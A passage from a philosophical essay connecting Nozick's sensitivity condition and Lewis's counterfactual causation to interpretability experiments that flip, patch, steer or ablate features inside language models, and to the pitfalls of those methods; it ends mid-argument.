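*Censored Vision* discusses a more extreme example of Lewis's. A person's eyes work normally, and the scene in front of her causes a matching visual experience. But a censor is ready to give her exactly the same experience if the scene were different in any way. Since the scene is the one he wants her to see, he does nothing. Her beliefs about what she sees have an ordinary causal history, but they would have been the same whatever was in front of her. Someone who thinks knowledge depends on how a belief actually came about will say that the idle censor makes no difference, while someone who thinks it requires an ability to respond to the facts will say that she has lost that ability, at least while the censor is there.

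### How Lewis saves causation

Preemption is a problem for Lewis's account of causation too. If a rock breaks a window that a bird would otherwise have flown into and broken, the breaking does not depend on the rock, but the rock still caused it. Lewis's solution is to say that one event causes another if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before.

In the freelancer's case, the middle event can be the inclusion of her article in the training data. This depends on Ruiz's victory, because the freelancer would not have written the article if Ruiz had lost. The model's belief depends on the article's inclusion. If the article had been left out of the data, it would still have appeared on election night, so the newspaper would still have dropped its report and the data would have contained nothing about the result. Ruiz's victory therefore caused the belief through these two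 steps, even though the belief does not depend on her victory.

One could object to the second step that if the article had been missing from the data, perhaps that would have been because the freelancer never wrote it, and then the newspaper would have printed its report after all. Lewis answers that we should keep everything earlier as it was and suppose that the article was published but somehow failed to get into the data, rather than trace the missing event back to a missing cause.

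The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that doubts about this theory's treatment of preemption led Lewis to revise it fairly radically. In the later version, which Goh (2020) sets out, one event influences another if various alterations to the first would have led to various alterations in the second. An event can still cause another through a chain of steps, each of which influences the next.

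### Why Nozick cannot do the same

Under Nozick's condition 3, the model knows that Ruiz won only if it would not have believed this had she lost. The steps between the fact and the belief matter only through their effect on whether the model would still have believed it. If Nozick instead required only a chain of dependence from the fact to the belief, he would let in beliefs that the sensitivity condition is supposed to exclude.

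*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman 1976) gives an example of the problem. Henry, like Peg, is unknowingly in an area full of fake barns. By chance he looks at a real one and believes that it is a barn. The barn causes his belief in the ordinary way, so there is presumably a chain of the kind Lewis describes. But if one of the fakes had stood there, Henry would have taken it for a barn, and most people are reluctant to say that he knows. Goldman agreed and gave up his own requirement of a causal connection. Instead, he required that the person be able to tell the actual situation apart from relevant alternatives in which the belief would be false. This is a counterfactual condition, and Goldman published it five years before Nozick published his.

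Nozick also handles backups by holding the method fixed. If the model's method is to learn from this freelancer, we imagine her reporting on a contest that Ruiz lost. She would have named the opponent, so the belief is sensitive after all. Barrington objects that this works only when the backup uses a different method, and that we can always invent a backup that uses the same one. For instance, Ruiz's supporters might have been ready to bribe the freelancer herself to report a victory if Ruiz lost.

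This objection is weaker than it looks, because the more the backup resembles the actual method, the less obvious it is that the belief is knowledge. Many people would hesitate to say that they had learned the result from a reporter who would have lied about it for money. Barrington's series of examples ends with a grandmother who sees her grandson running fast and believes he is well. If he had been sick and run sluggishly, she would have thought he was putting on weight. Barrington is confident that she knows he is well, but a defender of Nozick can reasonably doubt it.

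These disagreements reflect two ideas of what a cause is. On one, a cause makes a difference to whether its effect occurs. On the other, it produces the effect through a process that leads from one to the other. Ruiz's victory produced the model's belief, through the count, the article and the training, but the model would have had that belief even if she had lost. Sensitivity is about whether the fact makes a difference to the belief. Production fits most of Goldman's examples better, although a common cause links two things without either producing the other. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* argues that really seeing something involves the productive kind of causation. Woodward keeps the two ideas closer together by holding that even a cause with a backup makes a difference once we control for the other potential causes. If we keep the supporters' newspaper silent, for example,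 the model would believe that Ruiz won only if she had. But we can't keep it silent when testing for sensitivity, because its false report is part of what would have happened had she lost.

### Whether the past may change too

Lewis's rule against tracing effects back to their causes creates another problem for Nozick. In one of Barrington's examples, someone sees lightning nearby and believes she is about to hear thunder. The lightning causes both her belief and the thunder, so this is a common-cause case of the kind Goldman allows. She seems to know that the thunder is coming.

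To find out whether her belief is sensitive, we imagine that no thunder is coming. We can do this in two ways. If we keep the lightning and suppose that it makes no sound, she still sees the flash and expects thunder, so her belief is insensitive. If we suppose that there is no thunder because there was no lightning, she sees no flash and doesn't expect thunder, so her belief is sensitive. A conditional read in the second way is called a backtracking counterfactual, because we reason back from the absence of an effect to the absence of its cause.

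Lewis needs to exclude backtracking counterfactuals from his theory of causation. A barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, but the pressure doesn't depend on the reading. Lewis says that if the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been faulty and the weather would have been the same. If backtracking were allowed, the pressure would seem to depend on the reading, and the belief about the thunder would seem to cause the thunder. He also has a more general reason to exclude backtracking, which is that he thinks a situation is closer to the actual one if it departs from it only at the last moment, because the two then share the whole past up to that moment. He thinks this holds even if the late departure takes a small violation of the laws of nature.

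Barrington argues that Nozick, unlike Lewis, must allow backtracking, because otherwise nobody could know from seeing lightning that thunder was coming. So the two theories use conditionals of the same form but need different rules for when those conditionals are true.

The choice also affects the model that inferred Ruiz's victory from reports about the other candidates on her party list. Calling its belief sensitive, as seemed natural earlier, assumes that if Ruiz had not won, the vote would have been different. If we instead keep the vote the same and suppose that a court struck only Ruiz off the list, the reports about the others stay the same, so the belief is insensitive.

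### The bombed country

A defender of Nozick might propose that we backtrack whenever a belief rests on a cause of the fact. But Barrington gives a counterexample in which the closest situation where the fact doesn't hold seems to keep the cause.

An official authorises a massive nuclear strike on a hostile country and confirms that it has wiped the country out. He knows that his friend Frank was there and concludes that Frank is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could have survived, but only by being covered in tin foil and standing on his head at the moment of impact, with his mouth full of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. Frank was not doing this, so he died, and surely the official knows that he is dead.

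Frank could be alive only if the bomb had never been dropped or if he had happened to be doing all of those things. The first situation would require nearly every person and object in the country to have survived, while the second would require only a strange few minutes in one man's life. Barrington concludes that the second is closer to the actual situation. The official would still believe that Frank is dead in that situation, so his actual belief is insensitive, and on Nozick's theory he doesn't know that Frank is dead.

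A defender of Nozick can question how Barrington measures closeness. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, Nozick says that he uses possible worlds for illustration and is not committed to any particular account of them. He invites readers to rely on their ordinary understanding of the conditionals. If people were asked what would have been the case if Frank were alive, few would mention tomato juice. They would more likely say that the bomb had not fallen, or that Frank had been somewhere else. Even Lewis grants in a footnote that some wordings favour backtracking. For example, it sounds right to say that if the barometer had read higher, that would have been because the pressure was higher.

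This answer leaves no fixed rule for when the past may change. If we backtrack exactly when doing so gives the right result about knowledge, condition 3 no longer explains that result.

The defender may do better by appealing to probabilities. On Roush's version, sensitivity depends on how probable it is that the official would not believe Frank dead, given that Frank is alive. If Frank is alive, it is much more probable that someone called off the strike than that he was humming upside down in tin foil, so the called-off strike counts for much more, even though it differs more from what actually happened. But Frank might also be alive because he had left the country without telling anyone, and the official would then still believe he was dead. The official's belief is sensitive on this version only if that was improbable, for instance because the official had spoken to Frank at home an hour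 before the strike.

An ordinary landslide has the same structure as this bizarre example. If Ruiz won by an enormous margin, the situation where the voters reject her is quite distant. The closest situation where she doesn't win may be one where an official finds the next morning that she forgot to sign a form, and declares her opponent elected. If reports of her landslide had already gone into the training data by then, the model would still have believed that she won. It would be odd if a bigger majority made it harder to know who won, so anyone who measures closeness by the amount of change has to explain why it doesn't.

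### Sensitivity without a connection

A belief can also be sensitive without any causal connection to the fact, most easily when the fact could not have been otherwise. Suppose a model guesses that 1,009 is a prime number. The number is prime in every possible situation, so the model could not believe this falsely. The belief therefore passes the sensitivity test trivially, even though it is a guess and the number did not cause it.

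Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, shows that adding the word "actually" to any truth makes it a necessary truth. If "Ruiz actually won" means that she won in this world, then it is true in every possible world. So a model's belief that Ruiz actually won is trivially sensitive, even if the model relied on the premature newspaper.

His main examples come from a debate about statistical evidence. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats but find that only 300 have paid. They sue John, one of the 1,000, for gatecrashing. There is a 70% chance that he is guilty, but it seems unjust for a court to find against him on these numbers alone. David Enoch and colleagues suggest that a court's belief in someone's guilt should be sensitive, and this one isn't, since the court would have believed the same about John if he had paid. Judith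 Jarvis Thomson suggested instead that his gatecrashing would need to have caused the evidence.

Blome-Tillmann separates these proposals with the case of Sarah, who watches every match in a pub because she can't afford the stadium. One day she sees people gatecrashing and joins in. The evidence against her is a security photograph of her in the stadium and the fact that 70% of the crowd gatecrashed. If she hadn't gatecrashed, she would have gone to the pub, no camera would have photographed her and nobody would have sued her. The court's belief is therefore sensitive, yet the evidence seems no better than the evidence against John. Blome-Tillmann holds that the case does not count against Thomson's proposal, presumably because Sarah's gatecrashing did not cause the statistics.

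Sarah's gatecrashing did put her in front of the camera, which complicates the example. A defender of the causal condition would have to say that the photograph connects the court's belief to her presence in the stadium but does not connect it in an appropriate way to her failure to pay. That is plausible, since she would have looked the same in the photograph if she had bought a ticket, but the defence then depends mostly on what counts as "appropriate".

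Another of his examples counts against both the causal condition and sensitivity. Hannah is the first to climb the fence at a rodeo, and hundreds of people follow her. The organisers pick her out at random and sue her using the resulting statistics. Her gatecrashing caused those statistics, and without it there would have been no case, so the court's belief is both causally connected and sensitive. Yet the court's evidence does not single her out. Blome-Tillmann's verdicts concern what a court may justly decide, which is not quite the same as what it knows, but it would be strange to say that this court knows that Hannah gatecrashed.

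Barrington gives similar cases outside the courtroom. In one, a student taking an exam has asked his roommate to stamp on the floor above if it starts to hail. He hears pounding on the ceiling and concludes that it is hailing. He is right, but there is no room above him, and the noise is the hail itself. He would not have formed the belief without the hail, but Barrington denies that he knows it is hailing. Barrington acknowledges that Goldman's demand for correct reconstruction excludes this belief. The demand does not exclude his last example, in which a man blames a power cut on a ghost. The man happens to be right, and aliens have secretly made sure that nothing except a ghost could cut his power. He understands the chain from the ghost to his belief perfectly, but he has no good reason to think that a ghost was involved.

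| Case | Causally connected? | Sensitive? | Does the subject seem to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer's article, with a partisan newspaper as backup | Yes | No, unless we fix the freelancer as the method | Probably |
| Henry and the barn | Yes | No | No |
| Thunder, keeping the lightning | Yes, through a common cause | No | Yes |
| Thunder, removing the lightning too | Yes, through a common cause | Yes | Yes |
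| Frank in the bombed country | Yes, through a common cause | No, if Barrington is right about closeness | Yes |
| Guess that 1,009 is prime | No | Yes, trivially | No |
| Sarah, who would have gone to the pub | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Hannah, the first over the fence | Yes | Yes | No |

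## What flipping a feature does, and how it can mislead

In the counterfactuals considered so far, we imagine that Ruiz lost the election and ask what the model would then have believed. A researcher who flips feature R intervenes much later in the causal chain, changing the activity inside the model only while it answers one question. The vote, the newspaper's reports and the training all stay as they were.

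### Setting a variable by hand

A barometer's reading usually falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. To show that the reading doesn't cause the storm, an experimenter could move the needle by hand and see whether storms follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that build on this idea. Very roughly, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. For the barometer, the change must not depend on the air pressure, so the experimenter might let a randomising device choose each reading. Storms would then be no more common after low readings than after high ones.

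A change of this kind is an intervention. It changes a variable from outside the system under study and affects the outcome only through that variable. A person doesn't have to make the change. A stray magnet that moved the needle would also count.

A causal model makes the idea precise. It lists some variables and gives each one an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes. Write Q for the question that someone asks the language model. The election then needs three equations:

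- D = f(F): the result determines what the reports state.
- R = g(D, Q): training on the reports, together with the question, determines what the feature encodes.
- A = h(R, Q): the feature and the question determine the answer.

To intervene on R, we replace its equation with R = r′, where r′ is the value we have chosen, and leave the other two equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(R := r′).

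A researcher who finds that R encodes a defeat has some reason to think that the reports described a defeat, but she learns nothing about the reports if she set R to that value herself. An intervention therefore follows Lewis's rule against backtracking, because everything before the change stays the same and only what comes after it can differ. Lewis had to suppose a small violation of the laws of nature to get such a change, but the researcher can make it by overwriting some numbers in a computer's memory.

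### From a feature to a measurement

She first has to find R. She can collect sentences about many elections, record the vectors the model computes for them in some layer, and train a probe to tell the winners from the losers. The probe gives her a direction in the space of vectors. Or she can learn a large dictionary of directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from the dictionary. She then looks through the dictionary for a direction that is active when the text concerns Ruiz's victory.

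Finding a direction doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers go on to intervene. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from BERT, an older language model. Probes could read a word's part of speech from its vectors with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information they relied on hardly affected BERT's ability to predict words.

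The word "feature" can also mislead. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes means a pattern inside the model and sometimes the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content. We use "feature" to mean the vehicle. The researcher can overwrite a vehicle directly, but she needs separate evidence that doing so changed the content from "Ruiz won" to "Ruiz lost".

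Next she chooses the replacement value. In activation patching, she runs the model on a second prompt, records its activity there, and copies part of it into the run on the original prompt. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher can replace its activity in one layer with the activity from "The Colosseum is in" and see whether the model now answers "Rome". In steering, she instead adds a multiple of a direction v to the model's vector h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. In ablation, she sets part of the activity to zero, which deletes information without replacing it.

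In the election example, the researcher could replace "Ruiz won" with "Ruiz lost" or with "the opponent won". Both replacements make p false, but they could have different effects. "Ruiz lost" doesn't identify the winner, so if R encodes only whether Ruiz won, flipping it might lead the model to guess, or to say that it doesn't know. The model will name her opponent only if it has the name from somewhere else, or if the researcher uses the second replacement.

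After the replacement, the later layers compute as usual from the altered activity. The researcher compares the probability of the new answer, a′, with its probability in an ordinary run:

**Effect = P(A = a′ | Q, do(R := r′)) − P(A = a′ | Q)**

If the flip raises the probability of the opponent's name from 0.04 to 0.78, the effect is 0.74. Researchers usually average this effect over many prompts, or count how often the expected answer becomes the most probable one. The two measures can disagree. A flip that raises the probability of the opponent's name from 0.04 to 0.45 has a large effect, but it counts as a failure under the second measure if Ruiz's name still has a probability of 0.50.

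### What the experiments have found

An AI system ran one of the newest experiments of this kind. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes the system, a group of agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that plan and carry out studies of other models. One study concerned the difference between what is true and what somebody believes. In a typical question, the model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The model then has to say either where the final is or where James believes it is.

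The agents ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B, a small open model, by their importance for each kind of question. Attention heads are the units that move information between tokens. Zeroing one head cut accuracy on questions about people's beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about reality stayed at 71%. The model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, so the drop was not due to general damage. Zeroing a different set of heads cut accuracy on reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on people's beliefs to 100%. A model that always repeated the belief mentioned in the prompt would also score 100%, so the perfect score is weak evidence of skill. Both experiments are also ablations, so they show which parts the model relies on but not what it would do with the opposite information.

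Researchers at Anthropic performed actual flips in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction from the average effect that changes in the model's activity have on its tendency to produce that token, now or later, over a thousand prompts. To replace one concept with another, they took the direction for each, v₁ and v₂, put them side by side in a matrix V, and measured how strongly each was present in the vector h. This gives two coordinates, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchanged the coordinates:

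**h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)**

If "spider" had a coordinate of 5 and "ant" a coordinate of 1, "spider" now has 1 and "ant" has 5. Everything in h outside these two directions stays the same.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most probable in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

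These flips might have worked only because the direction for "spider" contained a little of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals also swapped the answers. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly, at different depths in the model. The concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

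They also represented each intermediate concept in a way that didn't depend on their special directions, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept. They split this representation into a part made up of their directions, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they ran the swaps again on 90 prompts:

| What the researchers swapped | How often the new answer came out on top |
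|---|---|
| The original directions | 60% |
| The part of the averaged representation made up of such directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, while holding the concept's coordinates along the special directions at their normal values | 6% |

Only a small part of what one can decode about the concept seems to have a large effect on the answer. A researcher who found "the feature" by decoding alone could easily pick something that has little effect.

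The best evidence that a flip changed a particular concept comes from applying the same flip to different questions. In the same study, replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave to the correct ones for China. Over a wider range of concepts and questions, however, the method worked in only 76 of 192 trials. It failed more often where the original concept had been only weakly present along its direction. The method also worked badly for number words, and the researchers can't tell whether the model computes with something else or they have the wrong directions.

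Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used activation patching to study an intermediate step that is not a concept like "spider". They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and the drinks are different, so the correct answer is "tea". The researchers copied the last token's vector from the run on the second story into the run on the first.

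When they did this in layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the vector already contained the answer. In layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Prakash and colleagues had predicted this. They think the vector in those layers encodes the position in the story of the drink to look up, not the drink itself. The second story's vector points to the drink mentioned first, which is beer in the first story. This is unusually good evidence for what a vector encodes, because a patch that only carried the answer across would have produced "tea". However, they used only stories the model had answered correctly, so the results don't show what happens inside it when it answers incorrectly.

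*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment at Anthropic that used a learned dictionary. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active while it computed the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When they activated features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople".

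In all these experiments, changing a model's internal activity changed its answers in specific and often predictable ways. But flipping a feature can change an answer that the model ordinarily reaches without it, and can leave an answer unchanged even when the model ordinarily uses the feature to reach it.

### Values the model never reaches by itself

Training adapts a model's later layers to the vectors its earlier layers normally produce. If a researcher inserts a very different vector, the later layers will still compute something from it, but the result may reveal little about how they normally work. The strength of a flip also matters. When the Anthropic researchers doubled the strength of their swaps, successes rose from 76 to 101 out of 192. But a double-strength swap leaves China more strongly present than France had been, so the additional successes are weaker evidence about what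 the model normally does with a country.

A model can still behave sensibly when an intervention puts it in an unusual state. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They decoded the board from the model's internal activity, then edited that activity to change individual squares. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. So later layers can process at least some unfamiliar states sensibly, but we can't tell from this result which ones.

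As a precaution, researchers usually take the replacement value from another run of the same model, as Prakash and colleagues did, so that the inserted vector is at least one the model can produce. They can also vary the strength of the flip and compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size. If the random change has as much effect, the effect does not depend on the feature's content.

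A value copied from a real run may still not fit the rest of the model's activity. Suppose the researcher copies in a value of R that encodes a defeat. The rest of the activity may still encode that Ruiz took office in May and appointed a new head of planning, a combination the model would never have if the newspaper had reported her defeat. Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that a patch can also change how the rest of the network processes the variable. The result may then depend on where the patch came from or how strongly the researcher applied it.

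### An answer through a dormant path

A flip can also change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). It arises when a researcher changes only part of a component's activity, such as one direction.

Suppose a component of the model outputs just two numbers, x and y. The number x is 1 when the candidate won and −1 when she lost, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use y, and a negative y would make the model name the opponent. But in ordinary use y is always 0, so the component has no influence on the answer.

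For Ruiz, who won, the component produces (1, 0). For a candidate in another town who lost, it produces (−1, 0). The researcher chose the direction in which x and y increase together, which separates winners from losers perfectly because x + y is 1 for winners and −1 for losers. She changes Ruiz's sum from 1 to −1 and leaves the difference, x − y, at 1, which makes x = 0 and y = −1. Because y is now negative, the model names the opponent.

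The direction encodes who won, and flipping it flips the answer, so the experiment looks like a complete success even though the component has nothing to do with how the model normally answers. The flip turned a difference in x, which the rest of the model doesn't use, into a change in y, which never varies by itself. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real language models, both in a task of completing sentences with names and in recalling facts.

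In the example, replacing the whole component reveals the problem. Copying both numbers from the losing candidate gives (−1, 0), which leaves y at 0 and the answer unchanged. When flipping a part has a much larger effect than replacing the whole, the researcher should suspect a dormant path.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such results need not be illusions. A network may spread a variable over several directions, including some that have no effect by themselves, so being able to split a direction into an inactive part and a dormant part doesn't prove that it is spurious. They seem right to warn against inferring too much from the mathematics alone. But their argument doesn't help when the component has no effect in ordinary use, as in the example, and the way to find that out is still to replace the whole component with values from real runs.

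### Backups inside the model

Sometimes a flip or an ablation has little effect even though the model uses the feature, because other parts of the model compensate. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues described an example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". A few attention heads copy the name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name. In *The Hydra Effect*, published the same year, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that when they disabled one attention layer of a larger model, a later layer often compensated.

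These backup heads are like the partisan newspaper that was ready to report Ruiz's victory if the freelancer didn't. The heads that normally copy the name cause the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on them, because the backups would have produced it without them. A weak effect is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing. Even the result about BERT's parts of speech doesn't show whether the model never needed the information or could recover it in another way.

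Prakash and colleagues found a different reason for a null result. Some of their stories included a sentence stating whether one character could see what the other was doing. Changing the model's activity on this sentence from "cannot see" to "can see" changed the answer between layers 10 and 23. Changing the activity on the later question worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither change worked alone, but making both together did. Someone who had tried only one of them there might have wrongly concluded that the information had disappeared. The researchers think that the model keeps a reference to the information in both places and retrieves it only if the two references match, so changing just one breaks the match.

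Researchers can avoid this problem by changing every copy of the information, or by holding the possible backups at their normal values while making the change. The table above includes a control of the second kind. Changing the rest of the concept's representation altered the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers stopped that change from affecting the coordinates along the special directions, so most of its effect passed through those directions.

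Holding other components fixed, however, changes what the experiment measures. A plain flip lets everything downstream respond, so it measures the feature's total effect. Freezing the backup components measures the feature's effect when nothing compensates for it. Both measurements are informative, but if a model's answer changes only when its backups are frozen, flipping the feature in an ordinary run would not change the answer.

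### Finding a fact and editing it

The history of causal tracing is another reason to be cautious about what an intervention locates. Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. They gave a model a prompt about a famous object, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added random noise to the vectors for the object's name, so that the model no longer answered correctly. Then they restored the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring it in certain middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the right answer back. They concluded that these layers were important for recalling facts, and then changed weights there to edit what the model had stored, such as the Eiffel Tower's location.

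In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing showed where to edit. For many individual facts, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The correlation was close to zero, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing results for that fact did.

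This result undermines the step from "changing the activity here changes the answer" to "the model stores the fact here", but it doesn't show that the tracing results were wrong. Tracing measures where restoring information during one run is enough to bring back the answer, while editing requires a place where a permanent change to the weights can override whatever the rest of the model contributes. A place can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

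Successful edits can also be narrower than they appear. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which an edited model returned to its original answer when the researchers rephrased the question. So if flipping R makes the model say that Ruiz's opponent won, the researcher should rephrase the question in several ways before concluding that she has changed what the model believes about the election. She could also ask who the mayor is, or who gave the victory speech.

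### Rival explanations of the same result

Even a flip that avoids all these problems may support several incompatible explanations. Joshi and colleagues explain what different kinds of evidence justify, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activity makes the model refuse more often, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism for refusal, since another might produce the same behaviour, or that the method will work on new kinds of prompts.

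Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods established. They present this as a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. For example, they count "encodes" as a strong causal claim, although researchers who write that a layer "encodes" something may mean only that a probe can decode it.

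Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that even tiny networks can have several rival explanations. They trained networks on simple logical tasks so they could search systematically through the explanations of how each one worked. Several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and several different algorithms could each pass the intervention tests. In the same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, one can match any algorithm to any network if there is no limit on how complicated the rule for translating between them can be. In their experiments, even untrained language models that could not do a task passed the test for implementing an algorithm that does it.

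A natural reply is to allow only simple translations, such as those that link each variable in the algorithm to a direction in the model's activity. This excludes the most absurd matches, but it assumes that models represent things in that simple way, and the intervention doesn't test this assumption. *Position* (2026), a paper about research into the inner workings of neural networks, argues that researchers should state such assumptions openly, test at least one of the central ones, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. It criticises presenting a good test score as though it made the assumptions unnecessary.

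In the election example, R might encode that Ruiz won, that the newspaper reported her victory, that she is the current mayor, or merely that the next word should be "Ruiz". All of these would normally be active together, and flipping any of them might make the model name her opponent. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example: a feature that seems to encode honesty might actually encode formality, if the honest texts that researchers used to find it were also the formal ones. To distinguish such possibilities, they recommend using examples that have one property without the other. For R, these could include elections where the newspaper got the result wrong, and winners who died before taking office.

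A feature can control some uses of a piece of information but not others. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were much the same for all eight passages they tried. So the swap changed what the model reported about the language but didn't affect whatever the model used to continue writing in Spanish.

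The same could happen with Ruiz. After a flip, the model might name her opponent when asked who won, but still write "Mayor Ruiz" in a story about the town. It would then be unclear whether the researcher had reversed the model's belief or only its answers to direct questions.

Joshi and colleagues raise a further difficulty. Showing that flips of a certain kind usually change the answer does not establish that *this* answer would have been different. On Pearl's account, establishing that requires working out the background conditions of the actual case, holding them fixed, changing the variable and calculating the result. They think activation patching supplies only the change, because researchers lack the causal model needed for the other steps.

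For a language model, this seems too pessimistic in one respect. The background conditions of a patient in a medical trial are mostly unknown, but a researcher with full access to a model has its weights, the prompt and every number it computed. If she also keeps any random choices the same, she can rerun the identical case with only R changed and see what the answer would have been if those numbers had been different. The rerun doesn't show whether the model would have given the same answer if it had believed that Ruiz lost. To know that, she needs to know what the numbers represent. If R encodes only what the newspaper reported, the rerun shows what the model would have answered if it had believed that the newspaper reported a defeat.

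## Does a successful flip show sensitivity?

Suppose the researcher has overcome these difficulties. She has good evidence that R encodes Ruiz's victory, she has ruled out dormant paths and other artefacts, and when she flips R the model names Ruiz's opponent. It is then tempting to argue that the model's belief is sensitive:

1. R encodes that Ruiz won because it varies with whether she won. If she had lost, R would have been different.
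2. Flipping R changes the answer. If R had been different, the model would not have named Ruiz.
3. So if Ruiz had lost, the model would not have named her.
4. That is what the sensitivity condition requires.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims people usually make separately. Williams and colleagues describe a feature, as a first approximation, as a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition that the model uses, which is close to premise 1. Experiments like those at Anthropic supply premise 2. The word "track" makes it easy to combine the two, because Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether language models track the truth, and philosophers call Nozick's account a tracking theory of knowledge. But Herrmann and Levinstein ask only whether a model internally distinguishes true claims from false ones and uses the distinction to produce its output.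 They don't claim that this would make its beliefs sensitive.

Much of the argument is sound. Premise 2 rests on an experiment rather than on intuitions about close situations. Step 4 is also reasonable, at least if we can infer the model's belief from its answer. Condition 3 requires only that the model not believe that Ruiz won, so it could answer "I don't know" instead of naming the opponent. The problems are in premise 1 and in the step from the two premises to 3.

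### Many elections and one election

The evidence for premise 1 usually comes from a probe. A probe receives only the model's internal activity, so if it can sort winners from losers, that activity must carry information about who won. But the probe sorts candidates from many elections, whereas premise 1 is about what R would have been if one particular election had gone the other way.

Suppose 1,000 towns each hold an election between two candidates. In every town, the newspaper goes to press before the count and names the leader of the final opinion poll as the winner. The poll leader wins in 950 towns. A model trained on these reports has a feature that marks the poll leaders as winners, and a probe for this feature classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 candidates correctly, or 95%. But if enough voters in any town had changed their minds on election day, the feature would have stayed the same.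 It usually matches the result only because a candidate's popularity affects both the poll and the vote.

Roush's probabilistic version of sensitivity can hide this problem. The model wrongly believes that 50 of the 1,000 losing candidates won, so the probability that it doesn't believe a candidate won, given that the candidate lost, is 0.95. But suppose Ruiz led the final poll. Among losing candidates who led the final poll, the probability is 0, because the model believes that all of them won. A probe's accuracy, like the figure of 0.95, describes the model's beliefs about candidates in general, and it can be high even if none of those beliefs would have responded to a change in the vote.

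A careful researcher would test the probe separately on the 50 towns where the favourite lost. She would find that the feature matched the newspaper there and not the vote, which would be strong evidence against premise 1. She would get this evidence by comparing the feature with the official results, without flipping anything.

Premise 1 also doesn't follow from the fact that R encodes Ruiz's victory. Philosophers disagree about what gives an internal state its content. Williams and colleagues mention its relations to the model's inputs, outputs, training examples and other internal states. On any of these views, a state must be able to keep its content when that content is false, since otherwise nobody could have a false belief. If Ruiz had lost and the newspaper had announced that she won, R would still have encoded, falsely, that she won. So R can encode her victory even if R would have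 been the same if she had lost.

### Counterfactuals do not chain

Suppose premise 1 is true anyway, because the newspaper waited for the count. The argument then joins two conditionals: if Ruiz had lost, R would have been different, and if R had been different, so would the answer. In elementary logic, "if a then b" and "if b then c" imply "if a then c", but this inference can fail for counterfactuals.

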